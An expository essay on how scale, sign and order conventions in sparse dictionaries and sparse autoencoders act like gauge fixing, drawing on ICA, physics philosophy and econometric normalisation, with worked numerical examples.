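# Scale, Sign and Order Conventions in Sparse Dictionaries as Gauge Fixing

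## Which parts of a sparse dictionary are left open by the data?

A sparse dictionary is a set of vectors chosen so that each data point in a collection is, at least approximately, a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers fit these dictionaries to brain recordings, sound and images. Since about 2023 they have also fitted them to the internal activity of language models, hoping that each vector stands for something a person can recognise.

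A sparse dictionary has many equivalent descriptions. Doubling a vector and halving its weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both or listing the vectors in another order. Software has to return one answer, so every method comes with conventions, such as vectors of length one, weights that are never negative, or components sorted by size. Some of these conventions only pick one of many equivalent descriptions, which physicists call fixing a gauge. Others look equally harmless but rule out solutions or change which solution is best. People use fitted dictionaries to judge how strong a feature is, how often it is on, whether it is positive or negative, and which feature comes first. How informative these judgments are depends on which kind of convention they rest on.

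### One sum and three ways to fit it

Write x for a data vector and d₁, d₂, …, dₘ for the vectors of the dictionary. On each data point every dictionary vector gets a weight, f₁ to fₘ, and the model is

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

A sparse dictionary approximates each data point x by a weighted sum of vectors, called the reconstruction of x. The vectors are the same for the whole data set, but the weights change from one data point to the next, and most of them are zero on any given one. A vector and its weight make up a latent. The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder vector, the weight fᵢ is its activation, and the product fᵢdᵢ is its contribution to the sum. Many versions also add a constant vector. We observe only the data points, so a fitting method must infer both the decoder vectors and the activations from them. It can change one and compensate with the other without changing the sum,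 for example by doubling dᵢ and halving fᵢ.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is one way to fit the model. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined it as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components as statistically independent as possible. The usual example, also used in *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000), is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. ICA users call the activations "sources" and the matrix whose columns are the decoder vectors the "mixing matrix". In the basic version there are as many sources as measurements, so once the mixing matrix is known, inverting it gives the sources. ICA requires the sources to be non-Gaussian (not bell-curved). They need not be sparse, but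 a source that is usually near zero and occasionally large is a typical case.

Sparse coding requires activations to be sparse rather than independent, and it allows more vectors than the data have dimensions. Given a fixed dictionary, it looks for the activations that minimize the error for each x, with at most k of them nonzero. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) discusses this problem alongside related modern methods and notes that most classical algorithms alternate between solving a relaxed form of it for many samples and updating the dictionary. This alternation is slow. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network's hidden activity as the same weighted sum of directions, so the sparse coding problem also applies to language models, with the network's internal vectors as x.

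A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the separate optimisation for each data point by training a small network to produce the activations directly. Its encoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b),

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. For a single latent this reads fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with wᵢ the latent's row of W and bᵢ its bias. The decoder is the weighted sum from above. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together so that the reconstruction comes close to x while few latents are active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the activity halfway through Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had about one million latents and the largest about 34 million, and on an average token (a word or piece of a word) fewer than 300 of them were active.

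### Scale, sign and order

All three freedoms come from elementary algebra. For any number c other than zero,

fᵢdᵢ = (c fᵢ)(dᵢ / c),

so one can multiply an activation by c and divide the decoder vector by c without touching the contribution. With positive c this is a change of scale, or rescaling. With c = −1 it is a change of sign. The freedom of order is simpler still, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

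That holds for the sum alone. A method also puts conditions on the activations, and a change of description counts as harmless only if the new activations meet them too.

The conditions of ICA are loose. If a source is independent of the others and not Gaussian, the same goes for any nonzero multiple of it, including negative multiples. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, puts the whole freedom into one line. With A for the mixing matrix, Z for the vector of sources and μ for the constant offset,

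AZ + μ = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹(Z − t)) + (At + μ).

Here P is any permutation matrix, which reorders the sources, and Λ is any diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal, which rescales them and may flip their signs. The vector t moves constants from the sources into the offset. This shift causes no trouble in practice, because users first subtract the mean from the data and require the sources to have mean zero.

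An SAE is stricter. Its activations have to come out of the encoder, so the rescaled activations must come out of some encoder as well. Take one latent and write u = wᵢ·x + bᵢ for the number that enters the ReLU. Multiply the row wᵢ and the bias bᵢ by c, and u becomes cu. If c is positive, then

ReLU(cu) = c ReLU(u),

because cu is positive exactly when u is, and both sides are zero otherwise. Now divide the decoder vector by c. The contribution becomes c ReLU(u) · dᵢ/c, which is the old contribution, and it is so for every possible x and not only for the training data. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same step for any hidden unit of this type, as a change from (w, b, a) to (αw, αb, a/α). The bias has to go along. A latent with bias −1 fires when wᵢ·x exceeds 1; double the row and leave the bias alone, and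 it fires as soon as the old wᵢ·x exceeds one half, which makes it a different latent.

A ReLU latent cannot be rescaled by a negative factor. If u = 3 and c = −1, then ReLU(cu) = ReLU(−3) = 0, whereas c ReLU(u) = −3. The latent is now zero on inputs where it used to fire and fires on inputs where u is negative, and no change to the decoder vector can correct this. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes the rescaling freedom of a ReLU SAE as holding for "any scalar", but it holds only for positive ones. The shift freedom of ICA disappears too, since adding a constant to a ReLU output moves its minimum away from zero, and no choice of encoder row and bias produces such a function.

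The amount of freedom therefore depends on the nonlinearity. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that hidden units can be reordered under any activation function, but can be freely rescaled only if multiplying the function's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, does not allow this rescaling, because doubling its input does not double its output. An encoder can also allow more freedom. Nelson and colleagues use one that permits negative activations, so they count two trained SAEs as the same if their dictionaries and activations agree up to order and sign.

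The harmless changes form a mathematical group, meaning that you can undo each one and that making two in a row gives another of the same kind. Leaving aside the shift, the two groups are as follows.

| | ICA with n sources | ReLU SAE with m latents |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for each latent | any nonzero number | any positive number |
| Order | any of n! orders | any of m! orders |
| As matrices | one nonzero entry in each row and column | the same, with positive entries |

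A theorem in *Complete or Sparse* (2026) also leads to the second group. It applies to a network with exactly as many units as true underlying variables. If the activations are nonnegative and a penalty on their energy is at its minimum, each unit must match one true variable, and only the order of the units and a positive scale factor for each remain undetermined.

The transformations in these groups leave the reconstruction unchanged, but a rescaling can change a training penalty that depends only on the activations. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute activations, therefore needs some rule about the lengths of decoder vectors.

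### Unit variance in ICA, unit length in SAEs

ICA researchers have treated these freedoms as part of the problem from early on. In Comon's framework, two mixing matrices are equivalent when each column of one is a multiple of a column of the other, which covers scale, sign and order. Hyvärinen and Oja list two "ambiguities". The first is that the variances of the sources cannot be determined, because any factor in a source can be cancelled by dividing its column by the same factor. They therefore require every source to have variance 1, so the mixing matrix absorbs the scale. They note that this leaves the sign open, but call that ambiguity "insignificant in most applications". In their own demonstration, the recovered signals have reversed signs, which they say has no significance. The second ambiguity is the order of the sources, which they do not fix.

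The sign freedom also appears in the optimisation. ICA algorithms look for directions along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible. Hyvärinen and Oja note that with n sources this search has 2n local maxima, two for each source, one per sign. The sign an algorithm finds depends on where it starts.

Hyvärinen (2013), in the later review *Independent component analysis*, calls sign, scale and order "rather trivial indeterminacies". He says nothing else is left open if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing matrix is square and invertible. If all the sources are Gaussian with equal variance, rotating them into one another leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so no amount of data fixes the vectors. Even the order matters in practice, because users check a result by running the algorithm from several starting points, and the components come back in random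 order each time and have to be matched up before they can be compared. More can be left open when a dictionary has more vectors than dimensions. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some such dictionaries, a second encoder reaches the same accuracy with different activations.

SAE users fix the scale by requiring each decoder vector to have length 1. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, implementations often normalise decoder vectors this way. Templeton and colleagues let the decoder vectors take any length during training. Afterwards, they divide each decoder vector dᵢ by its length and multiply the activation fᵢ by that length. The "feature activation" they report is this product, the contribution norm.

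Both rules remove the same freedom, but they put the scale in different places. The ICA rule gives each source unit variance, so the source's typical (root-mean-square) size is 1 and the length of its column is the typical size of its contribution. The SAE rule gives each column unit length, so the column specifies only a direction and the activation gives the size of the contribution on each input. A reader used to ICA papers therefore can't compare contributions in SAE papers by column length, which is always 1.

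Unlike unit length, which is a property of the vector alone, unit variance depends on the data set. Suppose a source equals 2 on an eighth of the inputs, −2 on another eighth, and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 1. If we double the data set by adding inputs on which the source is 0, the variance falls to 1/2. The unit-variance rule then requires multiplying the source by √2 and dividing its column by √2, even though nothing about the original inputs has changed.

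A cost function can also fix the scale without an explicit rule. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses a cost that adds, for each latent, the squared length of its decoder vector to the squared sum of its activations over the data. Rescaling makes one term grow and the other shrink, and the total is smallest where the two are equal. Training therefore ends at a definite scale, which generally gives neither unit-length decoder vectors nor unit-variance activations. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accordingly warns that setting an activation to 1 in two different dictionaries need not be the same intervention on the model, and recommends that researchers record the decoder norms when comparing dictionaries.

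### Gauge, gauge fixing and invariants

Anyone who writes down heights has to choose a zero. Suppose a hilltop is 300 metres above sea level and the river below it is at 120 metres. On a local map with its zero at the river, the heights are 180 and 0. Both lists are correct, and so is any list made by adding the same number to every height. Lists that differ only in this way are equivalent, and all the correct lists for one landscape form a single equivalence class.

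A gauge is a choice among the equivalent descriptions, and gauge fixing is a rule that picks exactly one description from each class, such as "sea level is zero". An invariant is a quantity with the same value in every description in a class. The hilltop is 180 metres above the river on both maps, so the difference in height is an invariant, but the number 300 on its own is not.

Wallace (2024), in *Gauge Invariance through Gauge Fixing*, defines gauge fixing for physical fields in the same terms, as a condition that picks out exactly one member of each class. To check that a standard condition qualifies, he verifies that some equivalent description satisfies it and that only one does. Conventions for dictionaries can be checked the same way. If no description in some class obeys the rule, the rule excludes solutions and is a substantive restriction. If several descriptions in a class obey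 it, some freedom remains.

Unit variance in ICA meets the first half of the requirement, because any source that varies can be rescaled to variance 1. It fails the second half because n sources still have 2ⁿ choices of sign and n! orders, which gives 48 descriptions of the same solution for three sources. Unit length in a ReLU SAE leaves only the m! orders, because the encoder already excludes sign flips. A small exception is a decoder vector that is exactly zero, which can't be rescaled to length 1. Wallace describes a similar problem in physics, where a gauge that makes a complex-valued field real and positive everywhere runs into difficulty at points where the field is zero.

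Rescaling changes the activation fᵢ and the length of the decoder vector dᵢ, but it leaves the contribution fᵢdᵢ and the reconstruction unchanged.

The word "gauge" is borrowed from physics, and not all of its meaning there carries over to sparse dictionaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) traces it to the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who in 1918 proposed a theory of gravity and electromagnetism in which one has to choose a measurement scale, or gauge, at every point of space and time. The theory failed, but physicists kept the word and now use it mainly for quantities like the electric potential. When Michael Faraday charged and discharged a hollow metal vessel with objects inside, the potential of everything inside rose and fell, but nothing else happened to the objects.

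In Weyl's theory and its successors, one may choose a different value at each point, as long as the choice varies smoothly. A sparse dictionary's scale freedom is one number per latent, the same on every input, because a factor that differed between inputs would need a decoder vector that differed too, and each latent has only one. This is closer to a change of units, chosen separately for each latent. Classes, rules and invariants work the same way in both cases, and they are the part of the theory worth borrowing.

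### An example with two latents

An example small enough to check by hand is a dictionary with two latents and ten two-dimensional inputs. Latent A has decoder vector (0.5, 0) and fires on two inputs with activation 8. Latent B has decoder vector (0, 2) and fires on five inputs with activation 3. Both latents fire on one of the ten inputs, and neither fires on four.

| Inputs | Activation of A | Activation of B | Reconstruction |
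|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | (4, 6) |
| 3 to 6 | 0 | 3 | (0, 6) |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

We assume that the data equal the reconstructions exactly. The dictionary is then a valid ReLU SAE, because an encoder with row (2, 0) for A, row (0, 0.5) for B and zero biases produces these activations. The decoder vectors have lengths 0.5 and 2, so they have not yet been normalized to unit length.

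## Is a quantity measured in a fixed gauge an artifact of that gauge?

Which of the example's two latents looks stronger depends on how they are scaled. As fitted, latent A fires at 8 and latent B at 3, so A looks stronger. Rescaling the decoder vectors to length 1 changes these activations to 4 and 6, so B looks stronger. If we instead divide each latent's activations by their standard deviation over the ten inputs (3.2 for A and 1.5 for B), the variances become 1, as in ICA, and A looks stronger again.

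| Scale | A when active | B when active |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 8 | 3 |
| Decoder vectors of length 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Activations of variance 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

All three rows give the same reconstructions, and each of these numbers depends on a convention. It may not follow that the numbers are uninformative about A or B. Philosophers of physics have argued over the same inference for decades.

### The argument that it is an artifact

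The argument fits in three lines.

1. Only invariants describe the world.
2. A value measured in a fixed gauge changes when we choose another gauge.
3. So such a value does not describe the world. It is a surplus of the description.

Most physicists and philosophers accept the first line. One common reason, given by Berghofer, François and colleagues in *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches*, is that physicists pick a gauge to suit the calculation and nothing in nature dictates the choice. Observation cannot settle the choice either. In electromagnetism, for example, one can compute the magnetic field from a vector potential, which assigns an arrow to each point of space, and many different potentials give the same field. The Coulomb gauge and the Lorenz gauge are two popular rules for choosing among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,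 on the standard analysis no experiment could show that the real potential obeys one rule rather than the other, because equivalent potentials have exactly the same observable effects.

In *Laws, Symmetry, and Symmetry Breaking; Invariance, Conservation Principles, and Objectivity*, the philosopher John Earman starts from Robert Nozick's idea that to be objective is to be invariant. He thinks parts of Nozick's version overreach, such as the suggestion that some laws are more objective than others, but he keeps a necessary condition. A quantity counts as a genuine physical magnitude in a given theory only if it is the same in all descriptions that are equivalent under that theory.

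Whatever fails the condition is what the philosopher Michael Redhead called surplus structure, meaning mathematical structure in a theory's formulation that its physical content could do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from scaffolding, which was never part of the content, like the Latin letters and base-ten numerals in a physics textbook. Redhead worried that gauge potentials, if they are surplus, give pure mathematics a "mysterious, even mystical" role in physics, because physicists rely on them so heavily. Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2018) argue in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous* that a theory needs this structure to represent a rich collection of local fields. A quantity can therefore be surplus in Redhead's sense and still be needed to write the theory down. The scale of a latent is a modest example, since a computer cannot store an activation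 without some scale.

The argument has the most force against explanations. In the textbook account of the Higgs mechanism, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force acquire mass by "eating" part of the Higgs field. That part is present in some gauges and absent in others. Earman objected, as quoted in *Gauge Symmetry Breaking in Gauge Theories* (2011), that "a genuine physical property like mass cannot be gained by eating descriptive fluff". He wanted philosophers to say what remains of the account once the gauge is removed.

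Richard Healey raised a similar complaint about the Aharonov–Bohm effect, in which charged particles pass on either side of a shielded coil. The magnetic field is zero everywhere the particles go, yet changing the current in the coil shifts the interference pattern they make on a screen. A natural explanation is that the vector potential, which is not zero outside the coil, acts on the particles where they are. Healey replied that there is reason to doubt that the potential is a physically real field, since it depends on the gauge, whereas the magnetic field and the shift of the pattern do not.

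### Naming the gauge makes the value invariant

Wallace accepts that equivalent fields describe the same physics. He objects to the second line of the argument, which is true of the statement "the potential here is 5", since a change of gauge can make it false, but not of "the potential here is 5 when we write the field in Coulomb gauge". To check the latter, we convert any potential in the equivalence class to Coulomb gauge and read off the value. A gauge fixing picks exactly one member of each class, so we get the same value whichever potential we start with.

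Maps work the same way. The river map puts the hilltop at 180 metres and the surface of the sea at −120, so its readers can also work out that the hilltop is 300 metres above the sea. Only the map that measures from sea level labels the hilltop 300, but the hilltop's height above the sea doesn't depend on which map is used.

Wallace makes this precise with three definitions. A descriptor is any function d that assigns something to each field φ, such as a number, another field, or a yes or no. It is invariant if equivalent fields always get the same value:

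if φ and φ′ are equivalent, then d(φ) = d(φ′).

It is complete if only equivalent fields get the same value:

if d(φ) = d(φ′), then φ and φ′ are equivalent.

The magnetic field at a single point is invariant but incomplete, since very different fields can agree at one point. A descriptor that returns the potential is complete but changes with the gauge. A gauge fixing is a function f that sends each field to the chosen representative of its equivalence class, so f(φ) = f(φ′) exactly when φ and φ′ are equivalent. It is therefore both invariant and complete, and gives one full description of each physical situation.

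Switching from Coulomb to Lorenz gauge changes both the number and the quantity it measures. A hill's height above the river and its height above the sea are likewise different quantities, and both are facts about the hill. The argument that a gauge-fixed number is an artifact therefore holds only when the number is reported without its gauge.

The reply depends on the rule fixing the gauge completely. Unit variance in ICA, for instance, leaves the signs open, so "the value of this source on input 7 at unit variance" could be 2 or −2, though its absolute value is well defined.

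Wallace then uses the unitary gauge, which makes the matter field real and positive everywhere, to answer Earman's demand about the Higgs mechanism. When the Higgs field is nonzero in the ground state, the theory written in this gauge contains a massive force-carrying field. That statement is invariant as long as it includes the words "in unitary gauge". Wallace concedes to Earman that the division of excitations between the matter field and the force-carrying field depends on the gauge, so he says the story about eating deserves "a grain of salt".

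### What remains wrong with most gauges

Wallace defends gauge fixing, but he thinks most gauge-fixed values are misleading because they look local and are not. For example, the potential in Coulomb gauge has an invariant value at each point that seems to describe conditions there, but calculating it requires knowing the magnetic field everywhere in space, with distant regions counting for less.

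He traces this to the fact that most gauge conditions constrain how a field changes from point to point. Finding the right member of the class then means solving a differential equation, whose solution at one point depends on conditions elsewhere. The unitary gauge avoids this problem because it needs only the phase of the matter field at the point in question. But in some settings the overall phase of a system relative to the rest of the world is a physical fact, and the unitary gauge removes it along with the redundant parts of the description.

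Berghofer and François, in *Dressing vs. Fixing*, reject Wallace's claim that gauge fixing is all we need. In their view, it hides the gauge-dependent information without removing it. The chosen potential is still an ordinary potential that one could transform again, so one has to check that each result does not depend on the choice. They prefer dressing, in which one builds a second quantity from the fields so that its response to a gauge transformation cancels the original field's response. The combination is gauge-invariant and belongs to a different mathematical space from the potentials.

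Their main example is the Lorenz gauge. Write A for the potential and ∂ for the operation of taking slopes. A gauge transformation replaces A by A + ∂α, where α is any smooth function. To bring an arbitrary A into Lorenz gauge, one has to add ∂λ for a suitable function λ, and solving the Lorenz condition gives λ in terms of A. If we had started from A + ∂α, the same formula would have given λ − α. The result would have been

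(A + ∂α) + ∂(λ − α) = A + ∂λ,

which is what we had before. Berghofer and François conclude that anyone who solves the Lorenz condition explicitly has built a dressed field, even if the textbooks call it a gauge-fixed one.

The two sides disagree more about what the numbers represent than about the numbers themselves. Berghofer and François grant that dressed fields and gauge-fixed fields correspond one to one wherever both methods work. They also find, as Wallace does, that the invariant potential is non-local. They think dressing adds a physical picture. In 1955 Paul Dirac described the dressed electron as an electron together with its surrounding electric field, and an instruction to use a certain gauge doesn't suggest that picture. This is a good reason to prefer describing the fields as dressed, but it doesn't undermine Wallace's point about invariance. Earman himself accepts related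 invariants in general relativity, such as the value of the electromagnetic field where four other fields take specified values, although the field's value at a point with given coordinates is not invariant.

### The same distinctions in a dictionary

None of these philosophers writes about sparse dictionaries, so applying their definitions to dictionaries is an inference. It is a small one, because the definitions require only a set of descriptions and a rule for which descriptions are equivalent.

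"Latent A fires at 8" is like "the potential here is 5", since rescaling can turn the 8 into any positive number. "Latent A fires at 4 when its decoder vector has length 1" is invariant, because we can start from any row of the table above, rescale the decoder vector to length 1, and get 4.

The dressing argument gives the same result by another route. If we multiply an activation f by c and divide the decoder vector d by c, the length of d becomes ‖d‖/c, and

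(c f)(‖d‖/c) = f‖d‖.

The length of the decoder vector is the dressing, and rescaling changes it by a factor that cancels the change in the activation. Multiplying the two gives 8 × 0.5 = 4 for A, the same number as normalising the dictionary first. The calculation also shows that this number is the contribution norm, the length of what A adds to the reconstruction. "Contribution norm 4" is therefore a better phrase than "activation 4", which readers might compare with activations on some other scale.

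These numbers are invariant, but they don't fully describe a latent because they leave out the direction of its decoder vector. A latent with decoder vector (0, 0.5) that fires at 8 on the same two inputs would have the same contribution norms as A but add a quite different vector to the reconstruction.

Wallace's worry about locality also applies here. It concerns how much of the dictionary and its surroundings one has to know to calculate a quantity that seems to belong to one latent.

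In a ReLU SAE, A's encoder row, bias and decoder vector determine its activation at unit length for every input. Its activation at unit variance also depends on the data set, because adding inputs on which A is inactive lowers the variance. A latent's rank depends on all the other latents. By contribution norm when active, B is first and A is second. Adding a latent with a contribution norm of 5 to the dictionary would move A to third without changing A itself.

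All of these quantities are invariant once we specify the convention and the data. But a unit-variance activation depends on the data set as well as the latent, and a rank depends on the other latents it is ranked against. When ranks differ between two dictionaries of different sizes, the difference may come from those other latents.

### The economist's version

Economists face the same problem when they model decisions. In a simple shopping model, a person buys a product if its appeal exceeds a random threshold. Multiplying both by ten changes nobody's purchases, so economists set the spread of the threshold to 1 and call this a normalisation. Gao (2026) examines what such a step can and cannot do in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*.

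Gao uses a stricter idea of equivalence than the usual one. Statisticians call two sets of unknowns observationally equivalent if they lead to the same distribution of data. Gao calls them modeling equivalent if the transformation from one to the other also preserves every assumption of the model. Gao's example is a model of friendships in which each person has an unobserved sociability, drawn independently of everyone else's. If the first person's sociability is subtracted from everybody's and the thresholds are adjusted to match, the model predicts the same friendships. The two versions are therefore observationally equivalent, but they are not modeling equivalent, because the new sociabilities all contain the first person's and so are no longer independent.

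A sign flip in a ReLU SAE fails the stricter test in the same way. It preserves the reconstruction but breaks the assumption that activations are never negative.

Gao defines a normalisation as a rule that picks one representative from each class of modeling-equivalent unknowns, which is what Wallace calls gauge fixing. Suppose a researcher wants to know a target q, which may be any function of the unknowns. Gao proves that if q differs between two members of the same class, then for some true values of the unknowns no amount of data can determine q. This is because the two members are equivalent under both the model and the data, so any set of values compatible with the data must contain both. A researcher can therefore identify q in all cases only if q is constant on every class. This condition is not sufficient, because other gaps in the data may also leave q undetermined.

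Normalising does not avoid this problem. Gao proves that it leaves the set of possible values of the original q unchanged. Normalising does produce a single number, but that number is the value of a different target, q calculated at the chosen representative. Gao and Wallace agree on this, though Wallace emphasises that the new target is a perfectly good invariant and Gao warns that it is not the target the researcher began with. In the shopping model, the probability of a purchase is the same at every scale, but the level of appeal is not. If someone claims that appeal rose by 20%, that figure may depend on the choice of zero.

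Gao illustrates this with the weather. A temperature rise from 1 to 11 degrees Celsius is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins. The Celsius figure is correct for distance from the freezing point of water but wrong for how much hotter the day became. The kelvin figure has a physical use, since a balloon of gas at constant pressure would expand by about 3.6%. Several invariants can be available at once, and which one to report depends on the purpose.

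A researcher can also introduce a problem after normalisation by adding a cutoff, a bound or a prior. Gao considers these safe only if they treat all members of a class alike, and otherwise calls them substantive restrictions. Suppose we discard every latent in the dictionary whose activation never exceeds 5. Of latents A and B, this removes only B on the fitted scale, only A at unit length, and both at unit variance. A cutoff on the contribution norm would remove A whatever the scale.

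### Two tests and three verdicts

A convention can affect a reported number in two ways. It may change only how the dictionary is written down, or it may change which dictionary training produces. We can distinguish these by rewriting the same dictionary under another convention and, separately, retraining under that convention.

Re-expression starts with a finished dictionary. We rewrite it in another convention, leaving every reconstruction unchanged, and recalculate the quantity from its stated definition. Whether the value changes can depend on how precise that definition is. "The activation of A" is 8 before the rewriting and 4 after it, while "the activation of A at unit length" is 4 both times because we return to unit length before reading the value. Re-expression requires no training, and often a line of algebra is enough.

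Refitting means training the dictionary again under the other convention. It can reveal differences that re-expression cannot, because rescaling changes terms in the training loss such as the L1 penalty. At unit length, A contributes 2 × 4 = 8 to the penalty and B contributes 5 × 6 = 30, so A accounts for about a fifth of the total. At unit variance, A contributes 5 and B contributes 10, so A accounts for a third. The reconstructions are identical, but the two latents' shares of the penalty differ, so training under one convention may shrink or drop a latent that training under the other would keep.

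Refitting under a different convention needs a control, because two runs under the same convention usually differ too when they start from different random seeds. Once the latents have been matched across runs, only a difference larger than this ordinary variation is evidence that the convention had an effect. That effect may still not come from the objective. Gradient-based training takes steps that depend on how the parameters are scaled, so a change of scale can lead it to a different solution even if the best solution is the same. Attributing the difference to the objective requires showing that the convention changed which solutions are best.

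Together the tests lead to three verdicts.

| Verdict | On re-expression | On refitting |
|---|---|---|
| A mere label | changes | no need to test |
| An invariant defined with the help of a convention | stays the same | stays the same, apart from ordinary variation |
| A result of a changed objective | stays the same | changes |

A's bare activation of 8 and its position as the first latent in a file are only labels. Its activation of 4 at unit length passes the test of re-expression, but it may still be just a result of the training objective. Refitting the dictionary can test this. If the new dictionary has a latent like A with contributions of about the same size, the convention has only helped to define the number. If that latent is much weaker or missing, the 4 is still a correct measurement of the first dictionary, but it describes the data and the training objective together, not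 the data alone.

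## Does the unit-norm rule for decoder vectors only fix the scale?

For a trained ReLU SAE, the unit-norm rule is a gauge fixing. But researchers usually impose the rule during training, when the scale of a latent can affect the loss. The rule may therefore affect which dictionary training produces.

### Why an L1 penalty needs a rule

Suppose that on some input a latent should add a vector of length 2, and that its decoder vector already points in the right direction and has length c. If the latent's contribution has length a, its activation is a/c. With an L1 penalty of weight 1, the cost is

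(2 − a)² + a/c,

where the first term is the squared error and the second is the activation. For a fixed c above 1/4, the best a is 2 − 1/(2c). For a shorter decoder vector it is 0.

| Decoder length c | Best contribution norm a | Activation a/c | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |
| 100 | 1.995 | 0.01995 | 0.02 |

The L1 penalty keeps falling as c grows and approaches zero without reaching it, so there is no best dictionary. The penalty also stops enforcing sparsity, because a/c is the same penalty that a decoder vector of length 1 would give with a penalty weight of 1/c. A latent whose decoder vector has length 100 receives one hundredth of the intended penalty for firing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that without some norm rule the L1 loss "can be gamed by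 making the latents arbitrarily small".

We can repair this in two simple ways. The first is to hold c at 1. The cost is then (2 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 1.5. This is 0.5 below the target of 2 because L1 penalties cause shrinkage. The second is to leave c free and penalize the activation times the decoder length. That product is (a/c) × c = a, so the cost and the best a are the same as in the first case for every c.

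Under an L1 penalty, the choice of length 1 for decoder vectors is arbitrary. If every decoder vector had length 2, all activations would halve, and doubling the penalty weight would restore the original problem.

### From equal variance to free lengths

Sparse coding researchers ran into the problem of growing vectors in the 1990s. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field fitted 192 vectors to small patches of nature photographs and got localized, oriented patterns much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. During training, they kept adjusting each vector's length so that all activations had the same variance, which is closer to the ICA convention than to unit length.

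Later that year, Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, explained that without a term to limit their growth the vectors "will grow without bound", and called the normalization "rather ad hoc". In the same memo, he also sketched a more principled way to limit growth. If we treat each activation as uncertain, with spread σᵢ, an error of that size in the activation causes an error of σᵢ‖dᵢ‖ in the image. The expected squared error then contains the term σᵢ²‖dᵢ‖², which penalizes long vectors. A preliminary trial gave much the same solutions as before, but Olshausen still normalized the vectors, so the trial did not test whether the rule could be dropped.

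SAEs for language models initially used unit-length decoder vectors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, using squared error plus an L1 penalty, and defined each feature direction as a unit vector. A training step generally changes the lengths of the decoder vectors, so the program has to rescale them afterwards. Bricken and colleagues also removed the part of each gradient that points along the decoder vector. Rescaling would undo the effect of that part anyway, but if left in, that part would still enter the running averages that their optimizer, Adam, uses to set its steps.

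The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) dropped the constraint. Decoder vectors could now have any length, and the cost became

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖,

where x̂ is the reconstruction of x and λ is the penalty weight. This is the second of the repairs above. It penalizes the contribution norm, which is invariant under rescaling. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, accordingly named it the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty.

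After training, Anthropic's researchers converted the result to unit length, to keep their analysis code simple:

wᵢ′ = ‖dᵢ‖ wᵢ,  bᵢ′ = ‖dᵢ‖ bᵢ,  dᵢ′ = dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖.

The decoder's constant vector stays the same. In the earlier two-latent dictionary, the formulas change A's encoder row (2, 0) and decoder vector (0.5, 0) to (1, 0), and B's encoder row (0, 0.5) and decoder vector (0, 2) to (0, 1).

The researchers believed that freeing the lengths and reweighting the penalty was their most important change since 2023. With large dictionaries, the old recipe had often given a higher loss, many dead latents (ones that never fire) or many near-duplicates. With the new recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead. However, they also changed the initialization and the training schedule and did not test every change separately, so the improvement can't all be credited to the change to the norm rule.

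### The same optima, reached differently

Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the switch in April 2024 did not change what SAEs optimize for. Any dictionary with free lengths can be rescaled to unit length if each activation is multiplied by its vector's original length. The squared error stays the same, and so does the norm-weighted penalty, which at unit length is the L1 penalty. The minimum loss is therefore the same in both problems, and a best solution of one becomes a best solution of the other after rescaling.

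Dorrell connects both problems to the cost mentioned earlier that penalizes ‖d‖² + s² for each latent, where s is the sum of its activations. Multiplying the decoder vector by σ and dividing the activations by σ turns the penalty on one latent into

σ²‖d‖² + s²/σ².

This penalty is smallest when σ² = s/‖d‖, where it equals 2‖d‖s. That is twice the norm-weighted penalty, so after adjusting λ all three problems have the same solutions up to scale. For latent A, ‖d‖ is 0.5 and s is 16, so the smallest penalty is 16. For B, ‖d‖ is 2 and s is 15, which gives 60. These are double the L1 penalties of 8 and 30 that the two latents have at unit length. Dorrell takes the scaling argument from *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2008), in which Bach, Mairal and Ponce looked for a version of dictionary learning without misleading local minima.

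The proof also covers ReLU SAEs, since their encoders can absorb the rescaling. Dorrell concludes that any gains from the April 2024 change must come from better optimization.

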